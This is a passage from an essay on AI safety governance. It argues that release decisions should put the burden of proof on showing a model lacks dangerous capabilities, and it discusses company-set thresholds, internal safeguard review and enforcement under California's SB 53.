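Under the "cannot rule out" rule, weak evidence favors adding safeguards. Suppose a company's tests leave a 20 percent chance that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If the safety team had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the model was dangerous, it would fail, and the company would release the model without extra safeguards. Under the rule, people who want to release the model without those safeguards have to show that it lacks the ability. A small, noisy trial like the one in Beam's report would then be a reason to add safeguards, not to announce that there was no material uplift.

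The formula for the required strength of proof supports this. If leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one, the company should omit them only if it is more than 95 percent sure that the model is harmless.

No company can literally rule out a risk, though, because even 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 percent. A company must therefore have some cutoff in mind, and if it does not publish the cutoff, it can choose one after seeing the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) shows how much discretion this gives a company. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments may be correct, since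 helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and interpreted the results.

The rule also covers only whether a model may be dangerous. A company that concedes this must still decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Conceding the danger is easy if the safeguards already exist, and it excuses the company from measuring exactly how dangerous the model is. The release then depends on the evidence for the safeguards. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leaders decide what is sufficient after hearing from an internal advisory group. The release team may have to persuade the safety team, but both work for the company that will earn the revenue. Safety cases and internal evaluators can expose a weak argument, but management can still accept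 it.

California's SB 53 could give the rule some force, because it lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty when a developer breaks a promise in its published framework. If a developer had promised safeguards whenever it could not rule out a danger, and had not applied them, she would have to prove only that it lacked the evidence to rule the danger out, not that the model was dangerous. She might be able to prove this from the company's own test records. A cautious company that made this promise would therefore be easier to penalize than a careless one that had promised nothing so specific, and its lawyers might advise it to delete the promise.
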